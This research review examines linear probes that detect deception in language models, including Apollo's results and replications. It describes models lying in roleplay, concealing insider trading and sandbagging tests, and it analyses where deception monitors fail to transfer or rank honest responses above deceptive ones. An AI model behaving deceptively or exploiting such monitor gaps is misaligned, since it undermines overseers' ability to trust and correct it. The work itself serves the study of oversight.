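The best-known result comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers.

Their main probe learned from pairs of short conversations, built from 306 true statements. One conversation opens with an instruction to be honest, the other with an instruction to be deceptive. In both, the user asks for a fact and the model replies with the same true statement. The probe reads only the reply and skips its last few words, so at every point it reads, the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Because the replies are identical, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reuse this design on a smaller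 model and describe it in detail in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

The probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) after layer 22, and a response's score is the average over its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it unchanged to situations in which the model played a character with a reason to lie, concealed insider trading, or deliberately underperformed on a test (sandbagging). AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They called such probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence against deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the probe also sometimes flags completely honest responses.

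Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) directly replicated part of this result in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They trained the same kind of probe at the same layer of the same model and got an AUROC of 0.963 on roleplaying. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 86.7% of deceptive responses. This was a positive control for their work on two Qwen3 models, where the method reached only 0.791 and 0.817, even though they used the evaluation data to pick the best layer and the best of ten instruction pairs. The method therefore works less well on some models than on others.

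### What counts as deceptive

The table shows what earns the label "deceptive" in six datasets that these and later studies use.

| Dataset | A deceptive example |
|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | The instruction asks for dishonesty, though the reply is true |
| Roleplaying | The model plays a character with a reason to lie, and lies |
| Insider trading | The model acts as a trader and hides its use of inside information |
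| Sandbagging | The model answers some test questions wrongly on purpose |
| MASK | Under pressure, the model contradicts a belief it states elsewhere |
| Expectation-inverted | The model is told to play a dishonest person, but the statement is true |

A probe trained on the first dataset may detect the instruction rather than any lie. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this by telling Google's Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have given the right answer anyway. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.999 on these cases and 0.998 on successful lies. Such a probe could still warn that a model has been told to deceive, as Kumar notes, but it can't show whether the user received a false answer.

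Natarajan and colleagues describe an example in which Gemma-2-9B played a Boeing spokesperson under orders to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software faults, the model answered truthfully. A probe trained with Apollo's default instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, while one trained with instructions about overt lies did not. They suggest that the first probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

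The last dataset in the table comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). A probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The labels can explain this reversal, since true statements are labeled "lie" in this dataset and a probe that picks up factual truth therefore learns it backwards.

### The replication on smaller models

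In August 2026, a replicator tested whether deception probes transfer between three of Apollo's datasets. They first recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROC values from Apollo's released scores, and all matched exactly. The match confirms Apollo's arithmetic but doesn't test the probe, because the scores were Apollo's own.

The new experiments used three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. All five read the responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. The replicator averaged the activations over each response at 27.5% of the model's depth, the same relative position as layer 22 of 80, and fitted one probe per dataset:

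- roleplaying, with 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues
- insider trading, with 80 and 91
- sandbagging, with 512 and 420

On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.468, close to chance, and 11 scores were below 0.5.

One pairing accounts for much of the low overall mean. Probes trained on roleplaying and applied to sandbagging scored 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273 in the five models, a strong reversal. The other 25 tests average 0.52, little better than guessing.

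Before running the transfer tests, the replicator set a minimum score of 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on held-out roleplaying examples. The model scored 0.9365. The replicator had switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests every dialogue once, because a single train-test split gave scores from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, with only about 17 honest dialogues in the test set. The replicator went ahead despite the narrow miss because scores rose with model size in the Llama family, from 0.863 to 0.908 to 0.936, which a broken pipeline would be unlikely to produce.

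The miss means little, because a standard approximation puts the standard error of the AUROC at about 0.014 for this many dialogues, four times the shortfall. More importantly, passing would not have shown that the pipeline could reproduce Apollo's result. Apollo's probe learned from instruction pairs and then transferred to roleplaying, whereas the probe in this check was trained and tested on roleplaying. The replication therefore has no positive control for the transfer it was meant to examine. The test that Casademunt and colleagues ran on the original model would be a suitable one.

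### What a reversed ranking means

At an AUROC of 0.157, the probe ranks the honest response above the deceptive one in 84.3% of pairs. A score so far from chance suggests that the probe detects a real feature, but that the feature's relation to the labels is reversed in the new dataset. A monitor that sends the highest-scoring responses to a human reviewer would send mostly honest ones.

Reversing the sign of every score would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.727 and 0.843. But nobody could know that the sign needs reversing without labelled examples of sandbagging, and anyone who has those can refit the probe, which gave an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model. The reversed probe would also fail on roleplaying, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama's AUROC would fall from 0.9365 to 0.0635. A monitor that scores both kinds of response would need to classify each one before choosing a sign.

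It is also hard to show that a reversal comes from what the probe learned. The replicator estimated standard errors of 0.012 to 0.016 by resampling the test dialogues, which rules out bad luck in the choice of dialogues but doesn't show how an arbitrary direction in the activations would score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) measured this for a different target, whether a language model replaces information in a text with information memorized in training. A probe trained on one form of this conflict scored as low as 0.18 on another, but random directions scored from about 0.1 to 0.9 on small contrasts of this kind, so the low score was unremarkable.

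Sandbagging may be similarly easy to separate from honest answers by accident. In Apollo's dataset, most deceptive answers are to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most honest ones are to questions from MMLU, a general exam. The source of the question alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so any direction that responds to dangerous topics will score well above or well below 0.5. The agreement between five models makes an accident less likely, but they are not five independent tests, because all five were tested on the same text and they come from two families.

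### What the replication cannot say about the original

The replicator says the results do not show that Apollo's findings are wrong. Each difference between the studies prevents readers from drawing a particular conclusion about the original.

| Difference | Apollo | Replication | Conclusion it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 70 billion parameters | 1 to 9 billion | The large model has no deception direction that transfers |
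| Writer of the test responses | The probed model | Another model | Probes miss a model's own deception |
| Training data | Instruction pairs | Responses from one of the test datasets | Apollo's probe fails to transfer |
| Format of the training responses | The same words in both classes | Different words, in dialogue or multiple choice | The failure concerns deception rather than wording or format |
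| Tokens scored | Some of the reasoning before the answer left out | Whole response | The reversal would appear under Apollo's scoring |
| Fitting | One training example per token | One average per response | The failure lies in the activations rather than the fit |

The training data matter most. Apollo's pairs prevent the probe from learning which words liars use, whereas a probe trained on roleplaying responses can learn them. If the roleplaying probe fails to transfer, that is therefore weak evidence about a probe trained on the pairs. The replicator also could not apply Apollo's released probe to the smaller models, because their activations have fewer dimensions.

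Probes may perform better or worse in larger models. On Gemma 3, Kumar found that a probe trained on roleplaying scored 0.854 on MASK in the 4-billion-parameter model but only 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Earlier work on truth probes, discussed below, suggests the opposite trend.

When a small model processes text that a large model wrote, the labels describe deception by the large model, not the small one. A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to detect that an answer is wrong, in which case its activations can't show that the error was deliberate.

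Kirch, Dower and colleagues compared the effects of borrowed text and a new domain in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (November 2025). They trained probes for eight behaviours, using responses that the probed model had written naturally and responses obtained in other ways. The source of the responses mattered, but a change of domain generally reduced performance more, and deception had the largest drop. This makes the change of dataset a likelier cause of the replication's poor transfer than the borrowed text. The comparison isn't exact, because the replicator used borrowed text for both training and testing.

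### The layer and the tokens

Other researchers have tested transfer to sandbagging on some of the same models and found no reversal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on roleplaying and used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, but read a layer near the middle. A September 2026 follow-up to the August replication varied which tokens the probe averages.

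| Test | Model | Training data | Depth | Tokens averaged | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction pairs | 27.5% | Selected response tokens | At least 0.96 |
| August replication | Llama-3.1-8B | Roleplaying | 27.5% | Whole response | 0.157 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | Roleplaying | About half | Whole response | 0.606 |
| August replication | Gemma-2-9B | Roleplaying | 27.5% | Whole response | 0.273 |
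| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Instruction pairs | About half | All but the last five | 0.518 |
| September follow-up | Llama-3.2-3B | Roleplaying | 27.5% | Whole response | 0.221 |
| September follow-up | Llama-3.2-3B | Roleplaying | 27.5% | Last four | 0.577 |

The two results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the reversal does not depend only on the model and the two kinds of deception. The layer is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but Yoo and Skapars also kept fewer examples and may have scaled the activations differently.

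Kumar offers indirect evidence that the layer matters. A probe at layer 27 of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma fell to chance when the model was told to write in styles such as slang or Shakespearean English. Adding four other styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to 0.983, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the collapse. But this second experiment used layer 34. On the same four test styles, the layer-27 probe had averaged 0.485, while a layer-34 probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer.

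Kumar argues that the choice of layer does not explain why probes transfer poorly between kinds of deception, because retraining them at the layer best suited to the new dataset did not help on average. The figures behind this argument are inconsistent. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average transfer score before retraining is given as 0.602, but the six scores it should summarise average 0.418.

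The September follow-up gives the cleanest comparison, because its two rows in the table differ only in the tokens averaged for training and testing. To test whether the format of the sandbagging responses caused the reversal, the replicator replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and kept the original label. They chose the four-token window using other models and settled on the analysis before running it on the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

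| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised one score and lowered the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448 over 912 responses. The replicator found that the code had split some training responses incorrectly, but fixing this reduced the difference only to 0.395. A researcher who had tried only one way of averaging would have drawn a confident conclusion about whether format raises or lowers the score, and that conclusion would have depended on which way they had tried.

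The fixed sentence also removes the reasoning that justified the label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of format. In exploratory tests, removing only the formatting tags did not meaningfully improve transfer, and on Gemma-2-9B the fixed sentence had almost no effect when the probe averaged over the whole response.

Natarajan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that the choice of tokens hardly matters. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, token choice explained 0.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 70.6% for the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions. The two findings can both be true because the 0.6% is an average effect, which can be close to zero if a choice helps on one dataset and hurts on another. They also trained their probes on short factual statements, where the beginning and end differ less than in a long response with reasoning.

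### What truth probes had already shown

The dispute about deception repeats an earlier one about truth. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering 18 datasets, eight ways of fitting a probe and ten layers. It compares each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy, and the top performer recovered 92.8% on average.

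It is easy to score high on that measure. If the best probe for a two-way question is 90% accurate, guessing already recovers 56% of that accuracy, and a probe that recovers 80% of it is right only 72% of the time. The result still shows that many probes carried over to some extent. In the discussion, a researcher who had worked on several of the datasets reported that truth probes seemed to generalise better in larger Llama-2 models.

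Ying and colleagues cite two other studies that found sharper limits on generalisation. Levinstein and Herrmann's truth probes failed on negated statements. Liu and colleagues' probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on new datasets when trained on one dataset, but generalised robustly when trained on more than 40. A probe that transfers poorly may therefore only need training on more datasets.

### The case for and against a shared feature

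Apollo's result is good evidence that at least some kinds of deception share a feature. The wording of the training replies cannot explain the result, so an instruction to deceive must change the large model's activations in a way that partly resembles the change when it lies in a role or conceals a trade. The shared feature could still be something broader than deception, such as playing a part. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with the same instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

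Ying and colleagues trained probes in the same 70-billion-parameter model on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but poorly on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that general truth directions exist.

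But joint training can succeed without a shared feature. Suppose factual falsehood moves the activations along one direction, u, and sycophantic lying moves them along another, v, at right angles to u. A probe along either direction alone detects only one of the two, but a probe along u + v detects both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Training on all but one kind of deception and testing on the one left out would be more informative, because there is no reason to expect a combination of directions for the other kinds to detect it.

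They also report that one measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. If the second probe was trained on the test dataset and is nearly perfect there, the first will do well to the extent that its scores agree with the second's. The measure shows how badly a transfer fails, but not why.

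To look for a shared feature, Yoo and Skapars split the roleplaying activations into their 100 main directions of variation and restricted the probe to the few that worked best on sandbagging. With about 14 directions, and weights learned only from roleplaying, AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the selection used sandbagging labels. Even if the two kinds of deception had nothing in common, about half of the 100 weights would have the right sign for sandbagging by chance, and the selection could draw from those. Repeating it with shuffled roleplaying labels would show how much selection alone can raise AUROC.

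They also selected directions without target labels, by having a language model judge from examples which ones looked general. AUROC rose only to 0.662 on sandbagging, but it rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading tests. The second result is better evidence that roleplaying and insider trading have something in common.

The main evidence against a single deception feature is that unchanged probes often fail on datasets where refitted ones succeed. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a probe with Apollo's default instructions averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, with individual scores ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Honest and deceptive responses are therefore separable in the activations on almost all of these datasets, but the direction that separates them varies, and some of these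 directions may track topic or format instead of deception.

Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and made a probe from each. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though they chose after seeing the scores. On artificial datasets for the 16 types, the matching probe ranked in the top three in eight cases, compared with about three expected by chance. Probes for six of the types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores, which suggests that the 16 types correspond to fewer than 16 distinct directions.

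The results fit several partly overlapping features better than one universal feature or a separate one for every dataset. The overlap can also change with training. Ying and colleagues found that, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying before the model was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. A probe's ability to detect a second kind of deception therefore has to be tested on the version of the model it will monitor.

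## Checking that a probe measures the new target and not a correlate

The deception probes mostly failed on new data. A refitted probe can instead score well on the new target by detecting a correlated property, such as the old target. The replication would then look successful even though it had only reproduced the original result. Correlated labels posed the same risk in the Toto audit.

### Scoring every probe on every target

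A researcher can detect this with a cross-target matrix, fitting one probe per target on the same activations and scoring every probe against every target's labels. Only the labels change from column to column, unlike in the matrix of transfer tests between deception datasets, where the inputs changed.

This invented example uses three yes-or-no properties of a signal: high frequency, high amplitude and noise. The test set contains all eight combinations equally often, and the scores are AUROC values.

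| Probe trained for | Frequency | Amplitude | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Amplitude | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The frequency probe is independent of the other two targets. It ranks signals perfectly by frequency and is at chance on everything else.

The amplitude probe also responds to frequency. Its output is 1 for high amplitude plus 0.5 for high frequency, so every high-amplitude signal scores at least 1 and every low-amplitude signal at most 0.5. It therefore separates high from low amplitude perfectly, but it also ranks high-frequency signals above low-frequency ones in three quarters of pairs. This row adapts an example from *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), in which two scores have the same AUROC for the target but only one changes with a second property.

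The noise probe is confounded. It was trained on data in which noise and high amplitude usually went together, and it detects only amplitude. On test data where the two labels agree in 90% of signals, its AUROC for noise would be 0.90, so the problem could easily go unnoticed. A perfect noise probe would score 0.90 for amplitude on the same data, so the off-diagonal scores (each probe's score on the other property) are also hard to interpret. The test has to remove the correlation, for instance by weighting all four combinations of noise and amplitude equally. Reweighting cannot help if the test set contains no noisy signals with low amplitude.

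The matrix is better for detecting overlap than for measuring it. In this noiseless example, the amplitude probe would score 0.75 for frequency whether it gave frequency a weight of 0.5 or 0.01. Holding the probe's own target fixed, much as the Toto audit did with other labels, makes the overlap easier to see. Among high-amplitude signals alone, the same probe ranks frequency perfectly, but that score doesn't depend on the weight either.

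### An early grid of 93 variables

Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, built a far larger grid from 140,000 retinal images. The images came from 68,000 people in the UK Biobank, a health study that also recorded variables such as age, sex, height and blood tests. The researchers trained one image network for each of 93 variables, then fitted linear probes for all 93 variables at 19 layers of every network, for a total of about 164,000 probes.

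This grid crosses the variable the network was trained on with the variable the probe predicts, so it can show whether training a network for one variable leaves another readable. The probe's score usually depended more on the probe's target than on the network's. Age and whether the image showed a left or right eye were easy to read from almost any network, perhaps partly because all the networks started from the same weights, pretrained on ordinary photographs. Probes usually did best in the middle layers, but when the probe's target was the network's own variable, the score levelled off or kept rising towards the final layers.

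Blumer and colleagues also tried to distinguish shared representations from mere correlation. They predicted each target from the true value of the variable the network was trained to predict, and separately from the network's prediction of that variable. Both usually predicted the target much less accurately than the activations did, so the networks had kept more information about the targets than those variables could supply. Blood pressure was an exception in the network trained on age, where age alone predicted it about as well as the activations did.

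The grid never scores a probe on a second variable's labels, so it cannot show whether a probe for one variable is detecting another. This matters for height. Networks trained on sex or blood testosterone gave better height probes than the network trained on height, and no height probe had an R² above 0.3. Suppose that men are on average 13 cm taller than women and that heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 6.5 cm. With equal numbers of men and women, sex then explains half the variance in height, so a probe that detected only sex could account for the entire result. Scoring the height probe separately among men and among women would test this.

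### Four concepts with controlled correlations

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran the matrix as described above. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, each with a known value for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

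One study fitted a separate linear probe for each of 11 concept values, at the middle layer of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe was almost perfect on its own value and at chance on the values of other concepts. On other values of the same concept, the probes scored below chance, as they should, because a perfect probe for the past tense would be wrong every time if scored on the labels for the present tense.

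The grammar also let them control how often concepts occur together. They oversampled positive sentences about science in the training data, raising the correlation between the two labels in steps from 0 to 1, and kept the labels uncorrelated in the test data. The probes' outputs followed the true labels equally well up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less well above that. In a second experiment, with past tense and passive voice, performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

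These sentences are short and come from a few templates, so the thresholds may not hold for ordinary text. If two concepts are perfectly correlated, no method can tell them apart from the labels alone, though Mueller and colleagues note that a few examples where the concepts differ are enough in theory.

### How far a correlate moves the score

Klein measured the size of the overlap by editing the input. Each experiment has a target and a nuisance, which is another property that may be correlated with the target. An edit changes only the nuisance, and the measure is

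CF = average change in the probe's output / average gap in output between the two target classes

The change counts as positive if it goes in the direction the training correlation predicts. Suppose the average service score is 8 points higher for reviews that praise a restaurant's service than for reviews that criticise it. If changing only the comments on the food from bad to good raises the service score by 4 points, CF is 4/8, or 0.5.

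The experiments used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. People wrote the food edits, and a language model wrote the others, which swapped the gender of a person in a biography, or added or removed negation or first-person words in a product review. Klein kept only edits that passed two further checks, also done by language models, that the target was unchanged. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap.

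For each experiment, Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes on data where the target and the nuisance variable agreed in 90% of texts. The probes differed in layer and fitting method. The table covers only probes that were statistically equivalent to the best one, with an AUROC within 0.01 of it.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | CF, Qwen | CF, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service sentiment | Food sentiment | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
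| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

Two probes for occupation can thus be equally accurate even though one responds more than four times as strongly as the other to a change of gender. Picking the more accurate probe does not solve this problem, because the rank correlation between AUROC and CF among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across experiments.

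Testing a probe's response to its target doesn't reveal the problem either, because a probe can respond fully to its target and almost as strongly to something else. In the restaurant data, edits that change only the service comments moved the best probes by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, about as far as they should. Food edits moved the same probes by −0.10 to 0.89.

Most of the probes' sensitivity to the nuisance came from its correlation with the target in the training data. When the two were independent in training, the average shift on biographies and product reviews stayed within 0.08 of zero. The two nuisances in product reviews support the same explanation. In the original reviews, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative texts, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. Yet after training on correlated data, probes were at least as sensitive to first-person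 words as to negation.

In restaurant reviews, by contrast, food edits moved the scores by up to 0.28 on Qwen even when the training labels were independent. The directions for service and food sentiment in the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so the network's own representations of the two probably overlap. Balanced training data can't be relied on to remove that overlap.

These results fit those of Mueller and colleagues reasonably well. Two balanced yes-or-no labels that agree 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range where Mueller's probes got worse. At 70% agreement (a correlation of 0.4), CF was at most 0.14 for the best probes in three of Klein's four experiments, but it reached 0.54 for service and food.

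The exact size of the food effect is uncertain. The checks accepted only 41% of those edits, and CF reached 1.15 across all of them. The people who wrote the edits also changed more of the text than the synonym placebo did, so some of the movement may come from rewriting in general. In product reviews, replacing "not good" with "bad" can make an opinion stronger, which slightly changes the target. None of this affects the main comparison, because all the probes in an experiment were given the same edits.

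Klein also tried selecting probes by their AUROC on development examples where target and nuisance disagree. The noise probe in the invented matrix would score 0 on such examples. On Qwen, this lowered CF from 0.69 to 0.54 for service and from 0.22 to 0.13 for occupation. Including probes fitted after erasing the nuisance direction lowered CF further, to 0.34 and 0.03, and reduced AUROC by less than 0.01. The method takes little work because it needs labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. However, it only helps with a nuisance that someone has already identified.

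### Separate to read, entangled to change

A clean matrix shows that probes can read two targets separately, but not that an intervention can change one without changing the other. Mueller and colleagues tested this on the same four concepts, using features from sparse autoencoders rather than the probes' directions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. These features also looked separate, since most were useful for predicting only one concept.

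For each concept value, they took the feature most correlated with it, set it to five times its highest value in training, and ran the rest of the model. Another set of probes, at the last layer, measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The intended value became more likely, but so did many unrelated ones. They scored each intervention by dividing the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts, ignoring signs. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder, two models and two levels of training correlation.

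The sum in the denominator covers seven to nine values, so a score can fall below 1 even when each of them moves much less than the intended one. With eight other values, a score of 0.25 means that each moved about half as much as the intended one on average, which is a serious side effect. A score of 0.84 means that each moved about 15% as much on average, which is a mild one.

Changing two features at once had almost exactly the same effect as adding up their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This additivity does not make the features selective. If the science feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and the past-tense feature raises it by 1, using both raises it by 3, which is perfectly additive even though neither feature should affect sentiment.

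The experiment gives a reason to be cautious about probe directions, but it doesn't test them. Setting a feature to five times its maximum also produces activations unlike any the model normally has. The last-layer probes were trained only on normal activations, so some of the apparent side effects may be measurement errors.

### Completeness against selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure an intervention's completeness, which is how fully it changes the property it is meant to change, and its selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, which compares a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones.

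Canby and colleagues use the grammatical number of the subject as their test case, in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The intervention tries to change "boy" from singular to plural in the activations without affecting the number of "keys". Separate validation probes measure both numbers before and after the intervention. Canby and colleagues trained these probes on data in which the two numbers are independent, because a probe that relied on the number of "keys" to predict the number of "boy" could not be used to check whether the intervention changed only "boy".

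When a property has two values and the intervention switches between them, completeness is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. Selectivity is

1 − d/m

where d is the change in the probability for the other property and m is the largest change possible from its starting point. Suppose the probe for "boy" gives plural a probability of 0.9 after the edit, while the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Completeness is 0.9. The probability for "keys" could have fallen by at most 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.8, or 0.625. Canby and colleagues combine the two as a harmonic mean, which they call reliability, here 0.74. Doing nothing at all has a selectivity of 1 but a completeness near 0, and the harmonic mean gives it almost no credit.

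Every method has a setting for its strength, and in every method, raising it far enough made the change more complete and less selective. An earlier version of the paper gives these figures for the last layer of BERT, each at the method's most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
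| FGSM | Switches the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The methods that remove a property did poorly on completeness. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should assign singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each, but with INLP its probabilities were about 0.33 away from that on average. Canby and colleagues suggest that the goal of removal may be the problem, because every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without one.

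The ranking of methods is less settled than the trade-off. In the earlier version, AlterRep led in BERT's last three layers and the nonlinear methods led in earlier layers. In the 2025 version, which also covers GPT-2 and three Pythia models, Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports a new method with perfect completeness and the highest reliability on all but one group of tests, where FGSM was more selective. When methods have perfect completeness, they differ in reliability only because of side effects.

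More complete interventions also tended to damage BERT's choice of verb more, so completeness matters when comparing effects across targets. Suppose a researcher switches frequency in a forecasting model with a completeness of 0.95 and the forecast changes, then switches phase with the same method and the forecast barely moves. If completeness for phase was only 0.4, the edit may have left most of the phase information in place, and the weak effect would be little evidence about whether the model uses phase. A strong effect with low selectivity would be just as ambiguous, because the edit might have changed the forecast by disturbing frequency.

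## How to design the replication and read a failure

Repeating the Chronos-Bolt frequency study with phase as the target raises most of the problems described so far. The following design keeps as much of the original study as possible. Any results used in the examples are invented.

### The claim and the changes

Pagani and colleagues ask how far forecasting models encode fundamental signal properties, but they test only frequency. Their result supports the claim that frequency is linearly recoverable from the decoder. That claim cannot extend to all the parameters of the input wave, because Chronos-Bolt standardises each window and so removes the amplitude and offset of a lone sine wave. Standardising preserves frequency and phase, so the claim worth testing is that both are linearly recoverable.

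Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give a good example of how to report what a replication changes. They repeated ConSim, a 2025 study that ranks methods of explaining a model's predictions by how well the explanations help a language model guess those predictions. (Poché also led the original, so the replication is not independent.) They list separately what they kept, including the types of prompt and three of the four datasets, and what they changed, such as the models being explained. Activations in the new models can be negative, so they also had to replace an explanation method that accepts only positive values with a variant.

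Because of these changes, they expected the broad ranking of methods to hold but not the scores. The ranking did hold, with three methods again beating no explanation and two staying near the bottom. They also tested a reconstruction of the old prompts alongside the new ones. The new prompts raised scores for eight of ten prompt types but left the order much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This comparison lets readers separate the effect of the prompts from that of the other changes.

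The replication also shows that a ranking can be reproduced and still not measure what it should. ConSim has a version that hides the class names to stop the language model from solving the task itself. Poché and colleagues added a baseline "explanation" that only names the class, and in this version it beat every real method.

The same kind of list for the phase study looks like this:

| Element | Frequency study | Phase study |
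|---|---|---|
| Model and input | Chronos-Bolt (Tiny), 512 samples | Same |
| Waves | Noiseless, whole-number frequencies from 2 to 250 Hz | Same |
| Probe sites | Four decoder blocks and the output layer | Same |
| Phases per frequency | As few as 3 (at 128 Hz), from shifting the window | 100 at random |
| Target | Side of a frequency boundary | Sine and cosine of the phase |
| Score | Space saving and accuracy | R², averaged over sine and cosine |
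| Test data | New windows | New frequencies |
| Controls | A random label for each window | A random shift for each frequency, and 100 untrained networks |

Several things change besides the target, so the study needs two positive controls. One reruns the frequency probe exactly as Pagani and colleagues ran it, to check the pipeline. The other probes for frequency in hertz under the new protocol. Without this second control, a gap between the frequency and phase results could come from the new test data or the new score.

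### Coding the phase and splitting the data

The waves are x[n] = sin(2πfn/512 + φ), and the probe predicts sin φ and cos φ. A linear probe that predicted φ directly could not exceed an R² of 6/π² (about 0.61), even if the activations encoded phase as a perfect circle.

The result also depends on which moment the phase refers to. Here φ is the phase at the first sample of the window and, because every wave completes a whole number of cycles in the window, also at the first sample of the forecast. By the middle of the window, the wave has advanced by f half-turns, which leaves the phase unchanged for even frequencies and shifts it by half a turn for odd ones. Suppose the network encodes φ perfectly, in the same two directions for all frequencies, but the researcher labels each window with the phase at its middle. The labels then have the right sign at 100 Hz but the wrong sign at 101 Hz, so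 a linear probe trained on all frequencies scores close to 0.

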